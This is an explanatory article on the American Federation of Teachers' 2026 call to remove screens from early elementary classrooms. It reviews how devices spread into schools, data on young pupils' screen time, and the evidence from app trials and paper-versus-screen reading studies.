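# The American Federation of Teachers' 2026 call to take screens and iPads out of early elementary classrooms

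## The demand, and how devices reached the youngest classrooms

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is a US labor union with 1.88 million members, including schoolteachers, classroom aides, college faculty, government employees and nurses, according to its *About Us* page. On May 27, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, proposed a ten-point plan for schools in a speech, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026). She asked for no screens from prekindergarten through second grade (roughly ages four to eight), including for online tests, unless there is a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs. For elementary schools as a whole, which in the United States usually run from kindergarten through fifth grade, she asked only for no student-facing AI, meaning chatbots, AI tutors and other AI tools that pupils use themselves. A fourth grader could still work on a laptop under the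 plan, but not with a chatbot. The union's summary of the plan, *Devices Down. Eyes Up. Hands-On* (2026), gives the same grade ranges.

### From the computer lab to the kindergarten iPad

People hoped that machines could let every child practice at their own pace long before classrooms had computers. Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, invented a question-and-answer device in 1924, and the behaviorist B. F. Skinner introduced a similar "teaching machine" in the 1950s. The pupil read a question on a sheet of paper and pressed a key to answer, and a correct answer brought up the next question. Teaching machines never caught on in schools. Rogelberg (2026), in *American schools weren't broken until Silicon Valley used a lie*, says this was because individual pacing fits badly with a class that moves through a grade together, and because pupils learned to master the machine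 rather than the subject, as Pressey later conceded in a letter to Skinner.

Computers entered ordinary classrooms as stand-alone machines. Weingarten, who taught civics at a Brooklyn high school, remembers the computers of the 1990s as "glorified typewriters with no internet connection." Pupils shared a few in each classroom or a single lab for the whole school.

In 2002 Maine became the first state to run a statewide laptop program, giving 17,000 Apple laptops to seventh graders in 243 schools in the first year. By 2016, 66,000 Maine pupils had a laptop or tablet. Educators call a policy of giving each pupil a device a one-to-one program. Around the time Maine's program began, Henrico County in Virginia leased 23,000 Apple computers for its high school students for $37.2 million over four years. Rogelberg, who collected these figures, also reports how Jared Cooney Horvath describes the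 sales argument of the period. Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher whom Weingarten cited in May 2026, is one of that argument's fiercest critics. He says companies and advocates persuaded schools that education was broken and that computers could fix it by adapting to each pupil's needs. The New York Times' *Chromebook Remorse* (2026) gives a similar account, saying that for more than a decade technology companies urged schools to buy one laptop per child, on the promise that this would democratize education and improve learning. The companies also hoped to win customers for life.

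The children in Maine and Henrico County were twelve or older. Los Angeles was more ambitious. In 2013 its school district, the second largest in the country, began buying iPads with the aim of giving one to every pupil from kindergarten up, loaded with lessons from the publisher Pearson. With the wireless networks the plan would have cost more than $1 billion. Some high school students got around the security filters within weeks, questions followed about how the district had chosen its suppliers, and the superintendent suspended the contract in August 2014. Anna Soffer, who teaches middle school in the city, recalled the thinking of those years for Gecker (2026), in *Techlash grows in education*: "technology is the future, so we need to put tech in every child's hands." (The same district voted in April 2026 to stop giving devices to children below second grade.)

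One argument for the Los Angeles iPads was that pupils would soon need them for tests, and in the mid-2010s that argument became hard for any district to ignore. In 2014 Utah introduced a computer-adaptive state test, which picks each question based on how the pupil answered the last one. Before then, Horvath told Rogelberg, computers in Utah schools "were just peripheral"; afterwards every school needed enough machines and bandwidth to run the exam. Many other states moved their tests to computers in 2015, when two multistate groups launched online exams. Federal law requires annual state tests in reading and mathematics only from third grade, so the exams didn't directly put tablets in kindergartens, but they gave schools a reason to get second graders used to a mouse and keyboard before the required tests began. Chromebooks, cheap laptops that mainly run Google's web-based software, suited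 the purpose, and by 2017 they made up more than half of the devices going to schools.

Some early-grade classrooms already had devices by then. A February 2017 photograph published with *Tech for Young Students* (Heubeck, 2026) shows a kindergartner in Flint, Michigan, drawing a heart on an iPad to send to a friend on Valentine's Day. But shortages were common in schools generally. In a survey summarized in THE Journal's *Research* (2014), 63 percent of teachers said their school did not have enough hardware. Even where devices were plentiful, they usually played a small part in lessons. The research organization RAND (2020) found that nearly 90 percent of English, mathematics and science teachers were using digital materials in spring 2019, most of them for much less class time than their main curriculum.

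When schools closed in March 2020, teaching moved online and children needed a device to attend class. Districts began issuing laptops and tablets to all pupils, "even kindergartners," as Heubeck recounts. Through three relief acts between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress gave schools about $190 billion, which they could spend on educational technology (devices and software for teaching, practice or testing) among other things. A separate fund of about $7 billion paid for devices and internet connections for use away from school. No public breakdown by grade appears to exist, so it is unknown how much of this money bought tablets for five-year-olds. Langreo (2026), in *How Much Time Are Students Spending on Tech in Classrooms?*, credits the federal money with helping to make one-to-one programs nearly universal. Gecker reports that when the 2021–22 school year opened, 96 percent of public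 schools told the National Center for Education Statistics that they had given devices to students who needed them. That figure doesn't show how many children received devices, since a school that lent out a dozen tablets counts the same as one that equipped every child.

### How many young pupils have a device, and how long they spend on it

Nobody seems to have tracked the share of early-grade pupils with a school device from year to year, and the available figures measure different things. Simba Information, a market-research firm, asked how much mathematics teaching was digital, and Education Week (2019) reported the results. New York Times reporters Claire Cain Miller and Sarah Mervosh informally surveyed 350 teachers in October 2025; ABS News Service reprinted their article as *350 Teachers Describe How Screens Are Taking Over Classrooms* (2025). The Consortium for School Networking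 (CoSN), a professional association of school technology staff, surveys districts, most recently in *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). K-12 Dive, a news site for school administrators, has compared CoSN's latest results with its 2020 figure.

| Year | What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Share of mathematics teaching in kindergarten through second grade that involved digital tools or content | about 22% | Education Week |
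| 2019 | Teachers, all grades, who said pupils at their school had an assigned device (asked in 2025) | about a third | Times survey |
| 2020 | One-to-one programs at the elementary level | 43% | K-12 Dive |
| 2025 | Elementary teachers who said that pupils at their school get devices for class by kindergarten | 81% | Times survey |
| 2026 | Districts with one-to-one in kindergarten through second grade | 78% | CoSN |

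The increase from 43 percent in 2020 to 78 percent in 2026 is surely real, but its size is less certain. The 2020 figure covers all the elementary grades, while the 2026 figure covers only kindergarten through second grade, where devices are scarcer. The 2026 figure also includes districts that let young pupils bring a device from home, as K-12 Dive points out, and it gives a rural district with 500 children the same weight as a city with 100,000. Nearly all of the 20 biggest districts told the Times that they supply devices from kindergarten or earlier. In CoSN's survey, 16 percent of districts plan no individual devices for kindergarten through second grade, twice the share that plan none for grades three to five.

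About 80 percent of US pupils of all ages now use a computer or tablet at school, up from about 50 percent before the pandemic, according to RAND's *As Classrooms Go Digital, Are Educators Ready?* (2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics says 90 percent of public schools have enough laptops or tablets for every child.

The time children spend on devices matters more than the number of devices in the room, since a device may sit in a cart for most of the day. The most useful measurement for the early grades comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where administrators logged the use of school Chromebooks over 23 days in April and May 2026. Cambridge Day (2026) reported that median daily use was around 17 minutes in kindergarten and 25 minutes in first and second grade, rising to an estimated 71 minutes in high school classes. Nearly all of the elementary use was for instruction. The logs cover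 only one district, and school committee member Luisa de Paula Santos observed that they leave out smartboards and every other screen in the room.

National figures are rougher. Most elementary teachers in the Times survey guessed that screen time was an hour or less a day. Lightspeed Systems, which sells filtering and monitoring software to schools, measures activity on the devices themselves. Its *Own the screen time conversation in your district* gives an elementary average of under 40 minutes a day in school for January to April 2026, though elsewhere the same page says "under 1 hour." The company leaves out days on which a device shows no activity, so a class that uses tablets for 40 minutes on two days a week would count as 40 minutes a day, when its average over the school week is 16. This makes the figure too high for an ordinary day, although the company might be expected to favor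 a low one, since it offers district leaders slides for answering worried parents. An undated Lightspeed Systems article puts the average for all grades at 77 minutes but divides those minutes among categories that add up to 108 percent, so its finer detail deserves little weight.

Together, these sources suggest that a typical child in the early grades spends about 15 to 40 minutes a day on a school device, though only Cambridge measured those grades separately. Practice also varies a good deal between classes. About 10 percent of elementary teachers told RAND that their pupils spend no class time on digital activities, while Modan (2026), in *1 in 4 elementary school teachers say students use devices*, reports that one in four elementary teachers say pupils use devices for main lessons.

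There is almost no data on how many minutes pupils in the early grades spent on devices before 2020, and the one hint that exists does not show a steady rise. Across all grades, the digital share of mathematics teaching in Simba's surveys fell from roughly 29 percent in 2013 to 25 percent in 2018. Logs of Chromebook use also leave out screens that a whole class watches together. EdSurge's *1 in 3 Pre-K Teachers Uses Generative AI at School* (2026) reported that, of about 2,000 public prekindergarten teachers RAND surveyed in spring 2025, 98 percent used online video or audio with their pupils and 92 percent did so daily or weekly, often for a song or a dance between lessons.

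### Why the devices stayed

The emergency that put tablets in kindergartens ended when schools reopened, but by then much of the school day depended on them. Gecker reports that many schools had moved money from textbooks, workbooks and printed handouts to digital replacements, so giving up the devices would have meant buying the paper materials again. About half of the teachers in the Times survey said their school's core curriculum required pupils to work online. The pressure to use digital materials is weaker in the lower grades. One in three teachers told RAND that their school or district requires them to use mostly or entirely digital materials, compared with one in two high school teachers.

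Testing was a reason to give devices to small children in particular. Teachers told the Times that children who cannot yet read or type need exposure to devices because most standardized tests now run online. These children listen through headphones and answer by touching the screen. First graders in one Detroit classroom take their district's tests on devices and practice reading with an AI tutor. The argument is somewhat circular, since schools teach young children to use screens so that they can take tests on screens. This is presumably why Weingarten's demand includes online assessments.

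Individual practice, Skinner's old promise, is still the official justification. CoSN (2025) suggests that teachers answer parents' questions about one-to-one devices by saying that the devices let pupils "work independently on curated, highly personalized learning tasks." In a kindergarten, working independently may matter more than the personalization. Heubeck describes a 2024 study in *Early Childhood Research Quarterly* in which 14 teachers from six schools in a large urban district discussed classroom tablets. The researchers concluded that tablets freed the teachers to work with small groups of other children or to give assessments. If so, a good part of the benefit goes to the four or five children at the teacher's table, and a study that tests only the children using the tablets would not measure that benefit.

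Teachers also use devices to fill time. Alice Rhee, a parent in Fairbanks, Alaska, volunteered in her son's school and noticed that kindergartners often got their iPads after lunch or recess, when they were hardest to settle. They began with i-Ready, a reading and mathematics program, and went on to other academic games. Her son came home talking about the coins he had collected and told her he was deliberately holding back so he could play as many games as possible at each level. Lisa Reas, a former fourth-grade teacher in Florida, told Heubeck that when it is too hot to go outside, the children go on computers and their teacher gets 15 minutes to plan the next lesson. Several teachers in the 2024 study complained that pupils had learned to get past the restrictions, and one kindergarten teacher said they "all learned how to get onto YouTube." Two parents and 14 teachers are too few to show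 how common any of this is.

Equal access also remains an argument for school devices. Advocates had talked of closing the "digital divide" between children with and without computers at home since well before the pandemic, and an elementary teacher in Maryland still makes that case in Education Week's *What Educators Really Think About the Benefits of Tech Use in Schools* (2026). Officials in the largest districts made a similar argument to the Times, and added that devices can translate in real time for pupils who are learning English, about a tenth of all pupils. The equal-access argument is strongest for a teenager with an essay to write at home, and weaker for a five-year-old, who has little homework that requires the internet.

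Teachers are divided, or perhaps individually ambivalent. About seven in ten in the Times survey would choose to use devices at least some of the time, but nearly three-quarters of those who use them said the devices distract pupils. A year later, Modan reports, two-thirds of teachers in another survey said they would support going paper-based instead. Both surveys cover teachers of all grades, so neither establishes what kindergarten teachers want.

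### Effect sizes, trials and the national test

Studies of whether the devices helped or harmed young children, rather than how many there are, use a few standard tools.

Researchers usually report the result of a classroom study as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose first graders who practice reading on tablets average 103 points on a test, those who practice on paper average 100, and the standard deviation is 15. The effect size is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2. The average child in the tablet group would then score higher than about 58 percent of the paper group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. A negative effect size means that the tablet group did worse.

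The same effect size represents less learning time for young children than for older ones, because young children learn faster. On standardized reading tests, children gain about one standard deviation between the end of first grade and the end of second, compared with roughly a quarter of one per year in middle school. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is therefore about a fifth of a year's progress for a second grader and most of a year's for a seventh grader. Applying a "months of learning" figure from a study of teenagers to kindergartners would give a badly wrong estimate.

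An effect size measures how large a difference is but doesn't identify its cause. Much of the argument about classroom screens rests on correlations, such as lower scores among pupils who spend more time on computers, or falling scores in the years after a state buys laptops. Screens may lower scores, but the correlation may also come from a confounder, a third factor related to both screen use and scores. If teachers assign extra software practice to children who are already behind, the heaviest users will have the lowest scores even where the software helps them. The pandemic is a national confounder, because one-to-one devices reached young children in the same spring that they began missing months of school.

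A randomized trial deals with confounders by assigning groups at random. Suppose researchers randomly pick 20 of a district's 40 first-grade classes to use a reading app while the other 20 carry on as usual. The two groups should start out alike on average in family income, teacher quality and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the app classes are ahead in June by more than chance would explain, the app is the likely reason. But children in one class share a teacher, so assigning 40 classes of 20 children provides much less information than assigning 800 children individually. A trial also tests only the comparison its designers chose. An app that beats "carrying on as usual" may have done so because it added 15 minutes of reading practice a day, in which case 15 minutes with a book might have worked as well.

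Single trials are often small and their results conflict, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes of many studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. If a study of 100 pupils finds an effect of 0.40 and a study of 900 finds 0.10, weighting by the number of pupils gives 0.13, while a plain average would give 0.25. An average over 50 studies of teenagers and two of kindergartners is very weak evidence about kindergartners. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published, which tends to raise the average.

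Most claims about national decline rest on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test. Samples of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 take its main reading and mathematics tests, and the results cover the country, the states and some large cities, not individual pupils or schools. The youngest pupils tested are nine or ten years old, so any effect of kindergarten shows up in their scores four years later, mixed with the effects of everything since. Most fourth graders who took the test in early 2019 had started kindergarten in 2014, when one-to-one programs for children that young were still unusual. Those who took it in early 2024 were in kindergarten when schools closed in March 2020. They were the first fourth graders in the NAEP samples to have spent both first and second grade in the years of mass device buying, but they had also lost the end of kindergarten and,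 in many places, much of first grade.

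## Trials of learning software with children aged three to eight

The most direct evidence on screens in the early grades comes from experiments in which young children used one program for a few weeks or months and then took a test. Researchers have published more than a hundred of these experiments, but Weingarten cited few of them in her speech. National test scores cannot isolate the effect of screens in kindergarten.

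Most of the experiments came after the first big purchases of devices by schools. *Measures Matter* (Kim and Gilbert, 2021) covers 36 studies of reading and mathematics apps for children from preschool to third grade. All but three appeared in 2015 or later, after Los Angeles had begun and suspended its plan to give every kindergartner an iPad.

### How the choice of test changes the result

Some of the most heavily studied software comes from onebillion, a British nonprofit that makes mathematics and reading apps for small children. Pitchford (2015), in *Development of early mathematical skills with a tablet intervention*, randomly assigned 318 pupils in the first three grades of one urban primary school in Malawi to three groups. One group used the mathematics app for about 30 minutes a day over eight weeks, one used tablets for something other than mathematics, and one had ordinary lessons.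 Comparing the first two groups helps separate the effect of the mathematics app from the novelty of using a tablet.

*Should Touch Screen Tablets Be Used to Improve Educational Outcomes* compares children who used an app with children who had ordinary lessons. The app group scored 18 percent higher on a test of curriculum knowledge, an effect size of 0.75, but only 4 percent higher on a test of conceptual knowledge, an effect size of 0.23. The first effect is about three times as large as the second, so how effective the app appears depends on which test is used.

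The gap is typical. Suppose an app drills the sounds of 20 letters. A test written by the app's developer, or by researchers studying the app, may cover exactly those 20 sounds, which children who spent the same weeks on other letters have had no chance to learn. A standardized test covers early reading as a whole and might include three of the 20. The narrow test usefully shows whether children learned what the app taught, but a school wants to know whether they became better readers. Format can matter too, since the Malawian children took their tests on tablets, which the app group had been using for weeks.

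Across 36 studies, Kim and Gilbert estimate an average effect of 0.43 on tests written by researchers and 0.17 on standardized tests. Some of that gap may come from differences between the studies rather than between the kinds of test. Within studies that used both kinds, the gap was only about 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance.

### The app against a teacher-led group

Most app trials are open to the objection that the children using apps simply got more mathematics. Outhwaite, Faulder and colleagues (2018) designed the trial in *Raising Early Achievement in Math With Interactive Apps* to address this. They randomly assigned 461 children aged four and five, within each class, to three groups in 12 schools in and around Nottingham, England. One group used two onebillion apps for 30 minutes a day over 12 weeks in addition to all their usual mathematics. Another used the apps instead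 of a daily small-group activity with the teacher, so their mathematics time stayed the same. The third had the usual lessons, including the small-group activity. Independent markers scored a standardized paper test, the Progress Test in Maths.

The 389 children who took the final test had improved on average in all three groups. Compared with children in usual lessons, those with extra app time gained 0.31 standard deviations more, and those who swapped the small group for the app gained 0.21 more. The second result is shaky because its 95 percent interval runs from −0.03 to 0.46, and it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction from the one predicted. A cautious reading is that the app did about as well as ten minutes or half an hour with a teacher and a few classmates, which is still better than critics of classroom screens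 would expect.

Kim and Gilbert calculated an effect of 0.01 for the same trial. They compared the groups' final scores, which were almost identical, whereas Outhwaite and colleagues compared each group's gains. The app groups had started slightly behind, by chance, and caught up. Comparing final scores while adjusting for starting scores would give a figure between the two. The apps came free from onebillion, and the schools already owned the iPads. UKCDR's *Unlocking talent through tablet technology* lists the funders of Nottingham's wider research on the software, who include the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, the Scottish Government and the Norwegian embassy.

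The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for experiments in schools, then gave £230,000 for a larger trial, and a different team, from the University of Oxford, evaluated it. The foundation's *onebillion* describes 1,124 Year 1 pupils in 113 schools, all of whom their teachers placed in the bottom half of their class in mathematics. Half the schools used the apps for 30 minutes a day, four days a week, for 12 weeks, according to the developer, onebillion, and the others carried on as usual. The pupils were about six years old when they took the final test, which was again the Progress Test in Maths.

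The results filed with the ISRCTN trial registry show an effect of 0.24, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.36. The interval was calculated as if children had been randomized individually, but whole schools were, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The trial is still the best evidence that an app can help children in the early grades, because it was large, had an outside evaluator, used a standardized test and had very few dropouts.

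Children from families poor enough to qualify for free school meals did slightly worse with the app than without it (−0.10), while the other children did better with it (0.35). The free-meals comparison included only 271 children, and its interval runs from −0.33 to 0.14, so the app may not have harmed them. The result is still a concern because these are the children schools most often hope to help with individual practice.

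The supervising adult seems to have mattered as well. The University of Oxford's *Evaluation of the University of Nottingham's onebillion Mathematics Intervention* describes activities meant to work without a teacher's help, but pupils tended to do better where the teaching assistant in charge believed their job included explaining concepts when children got stuck. The evaluators found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it still needs to be tested.

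### What "three months' progress" means

The foundation summarizes the Year 1 trial as three months' additional progress. The app group averaged 8.43 marks and the comparison group 7.41. The difference of 1.02 marks is 0.24 standard deviations (1.02 ÷ 4.25). Children of this age gain roughly one standard deviation in a year, so 0.24 standard deviations is about 2.9 months' progress (0.24 × 12).

Twelve weeks of daily practice brought the average child one extra mark. "Three months" is a fair translation of that, but it's much less certain than it sounds. The same calculation gives 1.4 months at one end of the interval and 4.3 at the other. The conversion rate of one standard deviation a year comes from other children taking other tests, and a rate of 0.8 would turn the result into 3.6 months. The children in this trial also all came from the lower half of their classes, where scores vary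 less than among pupils in general. Dividing by a smaller spread makes the effect size larger, so the figure for a whole class would be somewhat under three months. Rounding distorts the results further. The foundation reports that children on free meals lost two months, although an effect size of −0.10 works out at little more than one.

The conversion does not mean that the children already knew what their classmates would learn over the next three months. It also does not show that their lead lasted, since they took the test at the end of the program.

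A trial in Malawi shows how badly converting effect sizes into months of learning can go wrong. Levesque, Bardack and Chigeda (2020), in *Tablet-based Learning for Foundational Literacy and Math*, made the conversion by dividing each effect by the comparison group's progress over the eight months of the study. An effect of 0.34 on overall literacy became 5.3 months. A smaller effect of 0.25 on reading comprehension became 18.7 months, because the comparison group had barely improved in comprehension and the divisor was therefore close to zero. The report advises extreme caution with such figures, but they are easy to quote without that warning.

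### Malawi: from two schools to a national program

The 674 children in that trial were aged six to ten and in second grade at two schools near the capital. One group used onebillion's literacy software and another its mathematics software, both in Chichewa, the local language, for 40 minutes a day. A comparison group had only ordinary lessons. The effect on literacy was 0.34 and statistically significant. The overall effect on mathematics was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, and the children using the software improved no more at addition than the comparison group.

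Neither school had electricity, and classes had up to 100 children. At the start, about half the pupils couldn't recognize any letters. After eight months, 77 percent of the literacy group still couldn't read any words of connected text, compared with 84 percent of the comparison group. These conditions make the trial limited evidence about an American kindergarten with one teacher and 20 children, because a tablet that is better than very little teaching may add nothing to a good lesson.

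Imagine Worldwide, a nonprofit that promotes the software in Africa, employed two of the three researchers. Its *Summary of Research on onebillion's Learning Software* (2023) counts at least nine randomized trials, five of them its own, and says they consistently showed significant gains in literacy and numeracy. However, its own eight-month trial did not show a significant gain in numeracy overall. Pandemic school closures interrupted a later two-year trial in two schools (Levesque, Bardack and colleagues, 2022). Imagine Worldwide's *Results & Impact* reports 4.2 months of additional literacy learning after 13 months of disrupted schooling, a smaller gain over a longer period than in the first trial.

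Malawi has since taken the software to schools across the country. Over 680,000 pupils use it for at least 30 minutes each school day, according to The Nation's *Tablets transform early learning*. The first-year evaluation, Imagine Worldwide's *Building Education Foundations through Innovation & Technology (BEFIT)* (2024), covered 500 schools but had no group without tablets. It compared schools that started in September, whose pupils averaged 31 hours of use, with schools that started in January, whose pupils averaged 21. The September schools scored higher at the end of the year, but the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant. The report allows about 10 minutes of each 30-minute session for handing out and collecting the tablets.

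The onebillion results don't clearly show that developers and their partners get better results than outsiders do, though it is reasonable to suspect this. Oxford's independent estimate of 0.24 falls between the two that Outhwaite and colleagues reported, and Levesque and colleagues published a mathematics result close to zero. The partner's interest is easier to see in the summaries than in the trials. The question remains open for apps in general because Kim and Gilbert did not sort their studies by funder.

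### Averages over many apps

The average effect across the 36 studies is 0.31, with similar results for reading and mathematics. Adjusting for small studies that may have gone unpublished lowers the average to about 0.20. Only six of the trials had more than 350 children.

| App | Grade or age | Children | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime Math (used at home) | First grade | 586 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.26) |
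| KinderTEK (mathematics) | Kindergarten | 473 | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.13) |
| onebillion mathematics apps, Nottingham | Ages 4–5 | 389 | 0.01 (−0.20 to 0.22) |
| Math Shelf | Preschool | 378 | 0.94 (0.72 to 1.16) |
| Unnamed mathematics app | Kindergarten | 365 | 0.10 (−0.13 to 0.32) |
| GraphoGame Rime (reading) | Second grade | 362 | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.16) |

*Source: Kim and Gilbert, who calculated the effects from final scores.*

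Five of the six effects are close to zero. The exception is Math Shelf, which also produced two of the other large effects in the collection, 1.07 and 0.63, in smaller studies led by the same researcher. The average of 0.31 therefore depends a good deal on results from preschoolers, small samples and one unusually successful program. A separate meta-analysis of GraphoGame, a game that teaches children to connect letters with sounds, found no significant effect on word reading.

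Besides the choice of test, the children's age and the type of skill were also associated with the size of the effect. Preschoolers gained more than children in kindergarten through third grade (0.35 against 0.17). The average effect was also larger for what the researchers call constrained skills than for unconstrained ones (0.31 against 0.14). Constrained skills are small, fixed sets of knowledge that nearly every child eventually masters, such as letter names and counting. Unconstrained skills include vocabulary and mathematical problem solving.

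In the researchers' final statistical model, the predicted effect for children in kindergarten through third grade is 0.27 on a researcher-written test of unconstrained skills. On a standardized test of the same skills, the predicted effect is 0.28 lower, or roughly zero. Testing constrained skills instead adds 0.17. The margins of error are wide, but these estimates make it plausible that an app can help a six-year-old learn letters and number facts faster, while there is little sign yet that it makes the child a better reader or reasoner.

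An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 is not a poor result in itself. Both groups in a careful trial are being taught something, and for that reason the statistician Elizabeth Tipton said in Chalkbeat's *A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts* that most effects are quite small and anything above zero would be encouraging. (She was answering Horvath, who sets a much higher bar.)

In *Measures Still Matter*, Gilbert, Young and Kim repeated the analysis with six more years of research. They found an average effect of 0.40 across 141 studies of children aged three to nine. Effects were again larger on researcher-written tests and for constrained skills, and they were smaller in randomized trials and in studies with more children. The increase from 0.31 to 0.40 therefore doesn't establish that apps have improved. Results also varied widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell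 curve with the spread the researchers estimate, about one in seven is below zero. The researchers conclude that apps can be useful tools, but that little evidence exists yet on large-scale use or lasting benefit.

### Apps at home and newer school trials

Unlike the others, Bedtime Math needs a parent. *Math at home adds up to achievement in school* (2015) reports an experiment with 587 first graders in which families read short number stories together on an iPad, while a comparison group did reading activities on one instead. The mathematics group learned more mathematics over the school year, especially the children whose parents were anxious about the subject. The app was mainly meant to start a conversation, so the result supports talking with children about mathematics as much as it supports using screens.

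Two trials in Chicago gave families of three- to five-year-olds a tablet loaded with mathematics apps. Kalil (2025), who co-directs the laboratory that ran them, describes both in *Parents, Math Apps, and the Future of Children's Numeracy*. The first enrolled 758 children from 30 publicly subsidized preschools. Some families got the tablet, some got a paper kit of games and activity cards, with or without weekly text messages to the parents, and a control group got a storybook. Six months after the program, the tablet children were ahead of the control group by about 0.20 on the Woodcock-Johnson, a standardized test, as were children whose families got the paper kit with messages meant to stop parents putting the activities off. The paper kit alone produced no gain. Kalil calls the gains significant, but *Boosting Parent-Child Math Engagement and Preschool Children's Math Skills* gives a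 p-value of .10, meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the materials had no effect.

*Closing Early Math Gaps by Parental Education with Technology at Home* reports the second trial, which also included richer families. Neither the apps nor the paper materials had an average effect among its 459 children. In a preregistered comparison, children whose parents lacked a college degree gained 0.17 from the apps, but the researchers found no significant effect when they grouped children by family income or starting skill. Use of the apps had fallen by 78 percent by the fifth month. A free tablet may well help some families who have few other materials, but the implications are less clear for a classroom that already has a teacher, counting blocks and picture books.

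The latest English school result is for Maths-Whizz, a virtual tutor that adjusts its lessons to each pupil. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that pupils aged six to ten in a 63-school trial used it for an average of 32 minutes a week and made one month's additional progress. Pupils on free school meals made two months' additional progress, the reverse of the onebillion pattern. Many pupils in the trial were older than children in the early grades.

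Teaching by adults remains a strong alternative to software. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Struggling year 2 pupils benefit from teaching assistant led maths programme* describes a trial in 226 schools in which teaching assistants worked with four children in each school for ten weeks. The children made two months' additional progress, and those on free meals made about the same. The two trials used different children and different comparisons, so their results don't show whether a software tutor or a teaching assistant is more effective. The teaching assistant costs more per child.

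### From 20 minutes of practice to a school day

The average program in Kim and Gilbert's collection ran for 32 sessions of 21 minutes, about 11 hours in all. A kindergartner at the Cambridge rate of 17 minutes a day would spend about 50 hours on a school device in a 180-day year. How children use the time differs even more. In Nottingham, groups of 10 to 15 children sat in a quiet part of the classroom with headphones on while staff kept them on task, and each child had to answer every quiz question correctly to move to the next topic. A log of minutes would not distinguish these sessions from those of the Alaskan kindergartners who got their iPads after recess and moved on to games.

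Kim and Gilbert say their averages are unlikely to apply to apps that were neither designed around research on learning nor rigorously tested. They cite an analysis of 258 educational apps used by more than 390,000 pupils in ordinary school conditions. Time on the apps had almost no correlation with test scores (0.01 in mathematics and 0.00 in English). Teachers may give struggling pupils more app time, which would hide a benefit, but large gains would be surprising with correlations this low. In a September 2026 report, the American Psychological Association demands better evidence from such products rather than a ban (Meltzer, 2026, *The American Psychological Association has entered the chat*).

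Very few trials have looked for harm. Kim and Gilbert knew of none that linked children's actual activity in an app to a broader set of outcomes, and they say researchers should examine social, emotional and attentional effects. *Secondary Benefits to Attentional Processing Through Intervention With an Interactive Maths App* reports that children's attention improved in a Malawian trial after 20 hours of use over eight weeks. This is mildly reassuring about a focused mathematics program, but the finding doesn't extend to YouTube.

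A bigger gap in the evidence concerns lost play and talk. In Nottingham, the children who used the app as an extra did so during times such as free play so that they wouldn't miss phonics. They used it for half an hour a day for 12 weeks, or about 30 hours, but the researchers tested only mathematics. The trial would have recorded a success even if those children's language or social skills had suffered. In Chicago, the less-educated parents who received apps did not spend more time overall on mathematics with their children, but they spent less of that time on paper materials and somewhat more on the tablet.

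An app trial can't settle what a whole school day with devices does. It compares children who use one program with children who don't, and both groups may also watch videos on the classroom screen or take tests on a laptop. It usually ends within months, while a child can spend four years in classrooms with devices between prekindergarten and second grade. A null result for one app also can't rule out a benefit to the small group that works with the teacher while other children use devices.

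No published trial appears to have randomly assigned early-grade classrooms to have screens or to do without them altogether. The closest is an experiment in Malawi, registered by Gray-Lobe (2026), that assigns schools to no tablet program, 150 minutes a week or 300 minutes a week. It covers the first four grades and measures attention, attendance and psychosocial indicators as well as literacy and numeracy. The results will show what happens when tablets are introduced in schools that had no such program. Nobody has yet run an experiment with children of this age on what the AFT proposes, which is to remove devices from classrooms that already have them, along with the online lessons and tests built around them.

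## Reading on paper or screen, writing by hand or keyboard

Weingarten said in her speech that people learn more from hard copy than from digital text, and more when they take notes on paper. She gave both as examples of less technology producing better results. Researchers have tested both claims in short experiments that compare paper with a screen directly, which makes them easier to check than claims about a national decline. But most of those experiments tested university students, who read and write very differently from small children.

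### Readers who read alone

*Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies in which people read closely matching texts on paper and on a screen and then answered questions about them. The digital texts had no links or web pages to navigate. Readers did slightly worse on the screen, with an effect size of −0.21, whether different people read in each format or the same people read in both. The studies covered about 171,000 people, nearly 166,000 of them in four large studies, but leaving those four out hardly changes the average effect.

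Suppose two pupils of average reading ability read the same text, one on paper and the other on a laptop, and then take a 20-question quiz. If the standard deviation of scores is 4 questions, an effect of 0.2 means that the paper reader gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 more questions right on average. Among 100 pupils who all read on paper, the paper reader's score would rank in the middle and the laptop reader's about eight places lower.

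Delgado and colleagues make the effect sound larger by describing it as about two-thirds of a year's growth in reading comprehension in elementary school. Like other conversions into learning time, this one depends on age. Using their own growth figures for each grade, the same effect comes to less than five months for a first grader and more than two and a half years for a sixth grader, which is absurd for a difference of one quiz question. Yearly growth is also a poor comparison because the experiments measured how well people understood a text they had just read, not whether children who read on paper all year become better readers.

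Three-quarters of the main comparisons used desktop or laptop computers, while many young children use tablets. *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper* (Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, 2024) combined 49 studies of tablets and e-readers and found that the disadvantage of screens compared with paper was about half as large. The table compares the two meta-analyses. Negative numbers mean that readers did better on paper.

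| Condition | Delgado and colleagues, mostly computers | Salmerón and colleagues, tablets and e-readers |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Time limit | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| No time limit | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Informational texts | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| Stories only | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Scrolling | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| No scrolling | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| School pupils | −0.19 (grades 1–6), −0.15 (grades 7–12) | 0.06 |
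| University students | −0.28 | −0.23 |

*Effects from studies in which different people read in each format.*

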